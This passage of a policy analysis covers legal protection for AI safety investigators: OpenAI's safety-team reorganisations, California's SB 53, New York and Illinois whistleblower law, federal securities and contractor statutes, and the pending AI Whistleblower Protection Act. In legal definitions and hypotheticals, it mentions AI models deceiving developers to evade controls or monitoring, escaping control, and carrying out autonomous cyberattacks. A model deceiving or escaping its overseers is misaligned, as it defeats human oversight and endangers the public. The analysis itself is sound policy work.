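Staff also left without being reassigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August. He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. An inquiry can lose its staff this way without any transfer for a court to examine.

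The handover is better documented in the case of Aleksander Madry, from July 2024. Madry had set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. CNBC reported that OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning less than a week before Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that the company had told staff the week before the news came out. According to Reuters, Altman said that Madry was working on a very important research project, and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". An earlier Reuters story, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, named the researcher Tejal Patwardhan as managing much of the team's work.

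The senators' letter can't have caused Madry's reassignment, which came before it, unless OpenAI knew the letter was coming. The Washington Post had reported earlier that month that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, which may be more relevant. But the report doesn't show that Madry had complained about the tests, and if he raised no concern, there was little to retaliate against. OpenAI also said he would have a bigger role in research, which makes it hard to call the move adverse under *White*. Madry hasn't publicly described it as a demotion.

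OpenAI named senior successors to Madry within days, which counts in its favor. But Weng left the company in autumn 2024, and by April 2025 Candela had left the team and OpenAI had spread the team's work across several groups. A reviewer who checked the handover only in July 2024 would have missed these changes. OpenAI has not said when it began planning to unify its safety work, which inquiries were open when Madry moved, or whether his successors had the same authority he did.

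In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. According to Data Phoenix, the company said the employees would do similar work in other roles but didn't disclose where.

Whether there was an investigation to hand over depends on what the team did, which OpenAI has described in two ways. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cited the company's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". When the team closed, OpenAI called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If the later description is accurate, closing the team wasn't interference with an investigation, though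 it may have been a bad idea. A list of what the seven people were working on in January would mostly settle the question. Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August.

### OpenAI's safety teams in July 2026

The changes at OpenAI in July 2026 are more worrying because they overlapped with an open investigation. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Chen wanted safety staff to influence models and launches earlier. Critics object that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product.

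The Financial Times reported that the Preparedness team ended in late July, though this is disputed. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added that Scandinaro, who had joined in February, was staying to study AI self-improvement, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

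At least one major inquiry continued after the reorganisation. In late July OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face attack, and on August 26 it published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The August pause in Astra's training also suggests that somebody was still running the tests and acting on the results. This is decent evidence that the company did not reorganise to stop the investigation, though smaller inquiries may have lapsed unnoticed.

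It's harder to say whether the new leaders have equal authority. The Preparedness team never had a veto, but one person used to be responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. Jain now has that role along with other duties, and in July she reported to an executive who also runs research. TNW fairly points out that warnings can accumulate in a central team, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. OpenAI hasn't said whether the three leaders can take a disagreement to the board themselves.

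OpenAI also has not said when it planned these changes. Wired reported the merger on July 10, after the security flags of June 27 and July 5 but before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Evidence that OpenAI planned the merger in May, before the flags, would largely clear it of suspicion. Scandinaro's move came after the disclosure, so the date it was planned has to be established separately.

Other parts of the company changed too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among the recent departures, and OpenAI had shut its video app, Sora. This supports the account of a broad clear-out before OpenAI goes public. But departures from a sales department are a poor comparison for changes to a safety team. It would help to know how many other research teams lost their leader or began reporting to someone else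 that month.

On this evidence, the July changes look like a reorganisation, possibly an unwise one. OpenAI appears so often here partly because reporters follow it closely, and a quiet transfer at another developer might never become public.

The timing of any one change at OpenAI is weak evidence of interference because there have been so many changes. Besides those above, the company closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 when the team's leader resigned. Counting Candela's exit, and counting the July 2026 changes as one event, OpenAI's safety teams went through six shake-ups in 26 months. If an investigator had raised a concern on a random day in that period, another shake-up would have followed within three months about half the time, even if nobody was reacting to her. Frequent reorganisation therefore makes it harder to detect a transfer that was a reaction to a concern. An inquiry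 lasting a year will also probably need at least one handover, so the company should decide before it begins who would take it over.

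## Checking whether California and other state laws protect the investigator

A dismissal can stop an inquiry and still be lawful if no statute protects what the investigator did. In California, the two statutes to check are section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 created for safety staff who warn of catastrophic dangers, and section 1102.5, an older law for any employee who reports a violation of law. Under both, the first step is to check whether the investigator was an employee, and the next is to check what she disclosed, to whom, and what she had reason to believe at the time.

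### Employees, contractors and covered employees

Both laws protect only employees, which leaves out a good deal of safety work. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and to red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses). The laws also leave out METR's staff, who work for METR and not for the companies whose models they test.

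LawAI suggests that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, even if her invoices call her a contractor. Unlike section 1107.1, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) also treats as an employer any "client employer", broadly a business that gets workers from a labor supplier. A red-teamer on a staffing agency's payroll may therefore have a claim under section 1102.5 against the AI company where she works.

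To use section 1107.1 she must also be a covered employee, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorization, and this leads to death, injury or property loss.
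- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No incident has to have happened. She only needs to be responsible for the risk of one.

It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI's broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since the theft of weights is on the list. A narrow reading might cover only the safety staff who handle catastrophic risks. A researcher who tests whether models can escape should qualify under either reading, but an engineer who happens to find the same problem while fixing a billing tool probably doesn't.

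Reassignment makes this worse. Suppose a company moves a researcher from incident work to a coding product in March, she warns of a danger in April, and the company dismisses her in May. The company could argue that she was no longer responsible for these risks when she spoke. She would answer that she learned of the danger while she was still responsible for them, and that SB 53 calls for a liberal reading of its terms. To avoid having to test these arguments in court, an investigator with a serious concern should put it in writing before a transfer takes effect.

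The employer must also be a frontier developer, meaning that it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies often keep the amount of computing they use secret, and in January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. An investigator who works at the company will usually know whether it meets the threshold.

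### Which dangers she may report

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's safety rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do it in one of these ways:

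- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. LawAI notes that a cyberattack doesn't count if a human directs the model, however large the attack. Bad medical advice from a model to thousands of people doesn't count either, and hundreds of deaths at different times might not be a "single incident". The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and answers publicly available elsewhere.

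The threshold depends on the size of a single incident, not the expected harm. Suppose one researcher sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that an escaped model kills 10,000 people, and another sees a 90% chance that it kills 30. The expected deaths are 10 in the first case and 27 in the second, but only the first researcher's warning can qualify. Whether it does depends on whether a court considers a 1-in-1,000 risk "material", which SB 53 does not define.

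The investigator doesn't have to prove the danger, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe in it. She may report it before anyone gets hurt, and she may report a violation even if it harms no one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that it protects reports made "before or after" harm, and the text supports him. The paper reported that, short of a predicted catastrophe, the law covers safety problems only after they have caused injury or death. That seems to confuse the list of incidents, which determines who is a covered employee, with what she may report.

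An investigator of the Hugging Face breach could point out that an autonomous cyberattack is on the list. She would still need grounds for thinking that such an attack could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, though the breach itself need not have done either.

### When an override breaks the law

If leadership has rejected the investigator's finding, reporting a violation is often easier than reporting a catastrophic risk, because it doesn't require a minimum number of potential deaths. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow their published frameworks, so such a company breaks state law if it breaks its own framework. Employees who don't qualify as "covered employees" can also report this under section 1102.5.

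Whether an override is a violation then depends largely on what the company wrote in its framework. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a chief executive has probably complied if they think the investigator overestimated the risk and record why before launching. If the chief executive agrees that the risk is unacceptable and launches anyway, the investigator may report it.

She should check which document is the company's framework under SB 53, since OpenAI has more than one. A promise made only in another document or a blog post may not have the same legal force.

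This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since it is hard to violate a promise to "consider" something. A company can also amend its framework to permit what it wants to do. It must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may be after the launch.

False statements are another kind of violation. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Reasonable, honest mistakes are exempt. In the invented case of the AI agent, a vice president said there were no escapes when there had been four. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. If the company repeated the vice president's claim in that summary, and the escapes bore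 on catastrophic risk, the investigator could report a false statement. It's less clear whether a false summary kept inside the company would count as a statement by the developer.

A frontier developer can also violate the law by failing to report an incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An employee with good reason to think that her company missed a deadline may report the failure.

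### Whom she may tell

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The last option means an evaluation researcher can take a concern straight to the incident team without going through the manager who wants the launch. Section 1102.5 covers a wider range of recipients, protecting reports of violations to any government or law enforcement agency and to any employee with the authority to investigate them, such as a compliance officer outside the safety team.

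Journalists and outside evaluators are on neither list. A researcher who tells METR about a hidden incident can't rely on either section, though she could if she told the Attorney General the same thing. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found it unclear whether members of Congress count as a "federal authority", and LawAI had the same doubt. An employee who testifies about a violation of law before a committee holding an inquiry has clearer protection, since section 1102.5 covers evidence given to a public body conducting one.

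Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an AI company can describe much of what an investigator knows as a trade secret, including test results and logs. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, has no such exception, so it gives a covered employee a better argument. She should still disclose no more than the recipient needs.

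Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If the employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share them with that person, but it must still share them with the others.

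SB 53 requires the channel to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify who runs it, and LawAI warns that employees may avoid it if it is run by the company's lawyers or by an executive they might accuse. The law also doesn't expressly bar the company from trying to identify the person who reported, and on a team of six the details of a finding may reveal who she is. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. If she reports sincerely on flimsy evidence, she has used the channel properly but may have no claim if the company identifies and dismisses her.

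The researcher in the opening example has a different problem: the company dismisses her halfway through her inquiry, when she may not have reported anything yet. Both laws protect disclosures rather than investigation itself. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliating against someone because the employer believes she "may disclose" a violation, but Section 1107.1 covers only retaliation for disclosing. If she was about to warn of a catastrophic danger that broke no law, a company that dismissed her before she reported it might violate neither section. She can reduce this risk by sending her manager findings as she goes.

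### Reports that are part of the job

Unlike most whistleblowers, safety investigators are paid to report problems. The company can therefore argue that a researcher was doing her job rather than blowing the whistle, and that executives learned nothing new because they had already read her report. If courts accepted these arguments, the people most likely to find a danger would have less protection than other employees when they reported it.

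When an employee reports a violation, California law rejects both arguments. Since 2014, section 1102.5 has protected a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Section 1107.1 doesn't repeat those words, but it protects only people who are responsible for these risks, so a court that excluded reports made as part of their job would leave very few reports protected.

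Aaron Killgore's case illustrates the rule. His employer, SpecPro, prepared environmental assessments for government agencies, and in 2017 it was assessing a plan to land Army Reserve helicopters at a site in Texas. Killgore learned that helicopters had already trained there for more than a decade. The Army's project leader told the team to leave this out and told Killgore to keep his colleagues from emailing about it. He said he told her and his supervisor that the omission would violate federal environmental law. The supervisor told him to do what the client asked, and fired him after the client complained.

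A trial judge dismissed Killgore's retaliation claim, partly because reporting such problems to the client was one of his normal duties. In *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC*, a federal appeals court reversed that ruling and sent the claim back for trial (Sanchez, 2022). It held that Killgore's reports could qualify for protection, that his supervisor was a proper recipient even without the power to correct the Army, and that Killgore needed only a reasonable belief that there was a violation. The court did not decide whether SpecPro had retaliated.

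SpecPro also argued that nobody could have broken the law before the Army signed the assessment, which happened after Killgore was gone. The court rejected this argument, which helps an investigator who warns that a planned launch would violate the framework. But Killgore lost a separate claim that SpecPro had punished him for refusing to take part in illegal activity, because he had objected without refusing. The Army's project leader also testified that she didn't recall him mentioning the law, so an investigator should put in writing which rule she thinks the company is breaking.

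The California Supreme Court rejected the "we already knew" argument a year later. A bartender complained to the owner of the nightclub where she worked that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing, since the owner already knew he hadn't paid her. Liu (2023), in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*, held for a unanimous court that a report of a violation counts as a disclosure even if the recipient already knows about the violation. Otherwise, he reasoned, workers would hesitate to back up a colleague's report, and employers and agencies would lose the corroboration. That reasoning suits safety teams, because a second researcher often repeats a test to check the first one's result.

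Liu also wrote in Kolla's that section 1102.5 does not protect a report that involves only a disagreement over a discretionary decision or a policy choice, a limit that could defeat many investigators' claims. An investigator who says "We should wait six weeks" is normally expressing such a disagreement, while one who says "We promised in our framework to finish this test before launch, and we haven't" is reporting a violation. The limit could also exclude a researcher's argument that outside evaluators should have more access, unless a law or the framework requires that access.

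A federal employee whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must prove more than other federal whistleblowers. If she reports something in the normal course of that job, she must prove that the agency acted in reprisal. FEDweek described a brief in which the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects federal whistleblowers, explained that supervisors need to be able to manage investigators in their basic work. That concern is fair, because an investigator who files a finding every week could otherwise connect almost any criticism from her boss to a recent disclosure.

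After an incident on an AirTran flight in 2003, Kim Farrington, a safety inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration, warned that flight attendants had not been properly trained on an emergency exit. She told the board that investigates air accidents and a manager several levels above her. Twenty years later, the board that hears federal employment cases found that all of this was part of her normal duties, so it applied the harder test and ruled against her. The government had also argued, according to the Fed Circuit Blog (2025), that she couldn't reasonably have believed she was disclosing a violation or a danger. The Federal Circuit left the ruling against her in place in *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2025). She then asked the Supreme Court to consider what "normal" duties means, and *Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden* (2025) supported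 her request.

The federal rule is narrower than it may sound. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Amicus Briefs Argue Against Additional Burden in Whistleblower Cases* (2016) opposed applying it to a purchasing employee and a teacher, because a general obligation to report wrongdoing doesn't make someone an investigator. The rule doesn't apply to private AI companies. But it could well apply to a government employee whose job is to evaluate AI models, and a company's lawyers might want a similar rule in a future AI law.

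### Criticisms of SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. According to the Public Press, an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

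Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower law. He told the Public Press that the more people it protects, the more of them might use it unfairly, and that AI companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The trade secrets argument is stronger against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting reports to the Attorney General. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before sharing those reports. A contractor who tests an unreleased model has also seen much the same secrets as an employee working alongside them.

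The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries has drawn the sharpest criticism. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk met it. Luskin called the law's burdens nearly impossible to meet. Both overstate the problem a little, since an employee needs reasonable cause rather than proof. But a cautious researcher won't know in advance what a judge will consider reasonable, so she may say nothing. The law would have been better if it protected reports of any serious danger to life and applied the threshold only to what companies must publish.

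Wiener replied that the law is a bold step because it protects warnings about practices that may be legal. It does extend section 1102.5, which covers only violations, although the Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, railroads and motor vehicles already protected such warnings. Luskin noted that employees can still sue under California's common law if an employer dismisses them for a reason that violates public policy. The penalties for breaking these laws and the rules on who must prove what are separate weaknesses.

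### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is stronger than California's in several ways. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports that are part of someone's job. It also protects the investigator if she reports a legal practice that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI reads this as covering serious harm to even a single person. She may report to a supervisor or a public body, including a member of Congress. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or evidence is likely to be destroyed.

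The RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It leaves employee protection to existing state law, according to the Public Press. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so failing to do either becomes a violation that employees can report under section 740.

Illinois's advanced AI law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An investigator there should check whether it protects her. Even if it doesn't, the state's general Whistleblower Act, as amended in 2025, protects employees who in good faith report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She may report to a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. The Act doesn't cover true independent contractors.

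| | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Only catastrophic ones |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | No |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Substantial and specific ones |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Substantial and specific ones |

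Suppose the researcher who thinks an escaped model will probably kill 30 people works at a company that has broken no law or promise. If she warns her manager, she is probably protected in New York or Chicago but probably not in San Francisco, even though California passed the AI law with whistleblower provisions. Which state's law applies usually depends on where she works, so a company with offices in several states can't assume the same protections apply in all of them. Bills in Congress could also displace some of these state rules.

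## Checking federal and European law

Federal law does little to protect the San Francisco researcher who expects an escaped model to kill 30 people. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employees. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts how Congress has instead protected workers in one industry at a time, including nuclear energy and airlines. Congress has not yet passed such a law for AI, so an investigator at an AI company depends mostly on securities law, which exists to protect investors, and on a law for federal contractors. She would have a better claim in the European Union if she reported a breach of EU law.

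### Safety findings that investors should have heard about

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a company to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a violation of federal law on shareholder fraud. The list does not include danger to the public. She may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the section may cover staff of listed companies with AI products.

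The section applies to companies that have registered their shares with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to subsidiaries whose results appear in such a company's accounts. It therefore covers Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of Alphabet, at least for employees in the United States. Federal courts have generally refused to apply it to people working abroad, and DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

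A private developer comes under section 806 when it lists its shares. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026, ahead of a planned share offering. Filing the statement is probably not enough to start the protection, which begins when the registration takes effect. Someone who lost her job a week before that would have a weak claim.

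Listing also gives an investigator more to report, because the company must keep telling investors about its risks. Anthropic warned in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning like that can mislead investors if part of it has already come true. In 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data, but Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that shareholders could sue over this.

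Suppose a listed developer warns investors that a model might one day escape its controls, and its investigator knows that one escaped in March. Section 806 probably protects her if she tells her manager that the filing misleads shareholders, but probably not if she writes only that the model is dangerous. If she honestly sees a connection to investors, she should therefore state it.

The Labor Department's review board has been fairly generous about which reports qualify for protection, though federal courts don't have to follow it. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the board revived the claims of two employees who had reported that colleagues falsified data in drug trials, without requiring them to show a fraud on shareholders. Faked safety tests for an AI model would be similar if the company used them to deceive a customer. In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), which involved an internal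 auditor, the board held that a report can qualify even if making it was part of the employee's job.

An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department hasn't made a final decision within another 180 days, she can sue in federal court, even if her contract has an arbitration clause. She can win her job back, along with lost pay with interest and compensation for other losses. *Murray v. UBS* (2024) dealt with how an employee proves that her report led to her dismissal.

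### Telling the SEC first

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him soon afterwards. He had not reported them to the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay.

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee who reports only inside the company isn't a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank. The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation.

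The order of events can therefore decide a case. Suppose an investigator tells her manager on Monday that the company is lying to investors about a safety test, writes to the SEC on Tuesday, and is fired on Wednesday for what she told the manager. Dodd-Frank protects her, even if the company never learned of her letter. It would not protect her if she waited until Thursday to write to the SEC. A phone call on Tuesday would not be enough either, because the SEC's rules require a written report.

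This gives investigators a reason to go to the government before their company has had a chance to fix the problem, which is bad for both. But the Court was reading a definition that Congress had written quite clearly.

One large advantage of Dodd-Frank for employees of private AI companies is that it doesn't require the employer to be listed on a stock exchange. A private developer can also defraud the people who buy its shares. An employee can sue without going to the Labor Department and may have up to six years to do so. However, appeals courts have let employers send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration.

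### OpenAI's exit agreements and Rule 21F-17

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule against KBR, an engineering company that had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had silenced, but KBR paid $130,000 in 2015 and changed the wording.

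OpenAI's exit agreements raised a similar problem. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. In May, after press coverage, OpenAI voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

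In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements, which they alleged could penalize workers who wanted to raise concerns with federal regulators. According to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, then asked OpenAI how often employees had sought to raise concerns with federal authorities and whether the SEC was investigating. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects the right to raise issues with any government agency, and Sam Altman said the company had never used its power to cancel equity.

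Altman's point helps OpenAI's reputation more than its legal defense, since the SEC penalized KBR without evidence that anyone had stayed silent. The defense depends more on whether the agreements clearly allowed employees to speak to the SEC. OpenAI also couldn't rely on being private, because in 2023 the SEC used the rule against Monolith Resources, a private energy company whose exit agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards. No outcome of the complaint against OpenAI is publicly known.

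The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so it doesn't cover a gag on telling California's Attorney General about a dangerous model. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an investigator who signs an unlawful agreement can report it but can't sue under the rule.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person isn't liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the person.

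### AI companies as federal contractors

Sayidali and colleagues write that federal protections for private employees generally apply only to reports of specific forms of wrongdoing, which leaves out most AI safety warnings. An exception that could matter a good deal is Section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code, which protects employees of federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A similar statute covers defense contractors. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

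An employee may report to, among others, a member of Congress, an inspector general, or a manager at her company responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. If the company punishes her, she can complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract.

It's unclear whether the danger must relate to the contract. A company would argue that Congress wrote this law to protect public money, and that a test of a consumer chatbot has nothing to do with the Pentagon. The employee could answer that other items on the statute's list mention a federal contract, while the words about danger do not. Her argument is decent but untested, so relying on it would be risky.

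### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), US Senate bill S. 1792, would remove much of this uncertainty. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, has long been concerned that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators do, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

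The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no test of job duties like the one in California's SB 53, so an engineer who finds a danger while fixing a billing tool has the same protection as the safety team. Any business that pays for someone's work can be the employer, whether or not it develops AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which backs the bill, would like it to protect more people than these employees and contractors. For example, the bill wouldn't prevent OpenAI from shutting out a METR researcher whom OpenAI doesn't pay.

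She may report any of three things:

- A violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI.
- A "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

A reasonable belief is enough for each. A developer that breaks its own safety framework may violate California law but not federal law, so she would have to describe the danger the breach created. A model's escape by itself would usually come under the second heading. It doesn't fit neatly under the third, which concerns a person acquiring the model.

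The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also appears in the law that protects federal employees. A leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), about Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after she told a newspaper that staff shortages had made parks and roads less safe. A federal appeals court said that whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify.

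If courts read the bill the same way, it could reverse the results under SB 53 for the two researchers in the earlier example. One saw a 90% chance that an escaped model would kill 30 people. That death toll is below SB 53's threshold, but the danger is very likely "substantial and specific". The other saw a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. SB 53 might protect her, but a court following *Chambers* could call her scenario improbable, and many of the gravest warnings about AI also describe a small chance of enormous harm.

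An investigator who reports a danger must also reasonably believe that someone failed to respond to it appropriately. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), proposes removing this language, partly because the bill doesn't define it. The wording fits poorly when a researcher reports a danger on the day she finds it, because nobody has yet had a chance to respond.

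The phrase turns every override into an argument about whether the chief executive's response was appropriate. Removing it would be better than making investigators wait for a bad response. A company could object that safety staff report dangers all the time, so without the phrase many of their findings might become protected disclosures, which would make later personnel decisions risky. But the requirement of a substantial and specific danger would still exclude routine findings.

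The bill protects reports to much the same recipients as section 806: regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the authority to act, but not journalists. It protects helping with a government or congressional investigation, but doesn't expressly protect conducting an internal one, and it leaves unclear whether it covers reports made as part of an employee's job. If the company dismissed the researcher before she reported anything, she would still have trouble claiming protection.

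Under the bill, a dismissed investigator would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If it made no final decision within 180 days, she could ask a federal court for a jury trial. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. The complaint would follow the procedures of a federal aviation law, which allow only 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the six-year period could miss that deadline and lose her claim.

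If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay, compared with $600,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could force her into arbitration or mediation first. Unlike the SEC's program, the bill offers no reward for reporting.

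LawAI judged that the bill meets almost all of its criteria for a good AI whistleblower law. The most reasonable objection is that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes systems that learn from data and improve, which could cover a bank's credit model, though it exempts common commercial products such as word processors. In response to worries about the danger standard, Sayidali and colleagues say that federal law has used it for decades and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

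### Where the bills stand in December 2026

S. 1792 has not become law. The Senate sent it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups sent a letter of support to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended coverage to contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

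In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked fast-track efforts on two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was still pending in November.

The bill may not become law as part of the defense bill, because the proposed amendment could be left out of the final text. Negotiators were still working on that text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defense bill's future uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill. Its chances may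 then improve, since Democrats will control both chambers and three of its original sponsors are Democrats.

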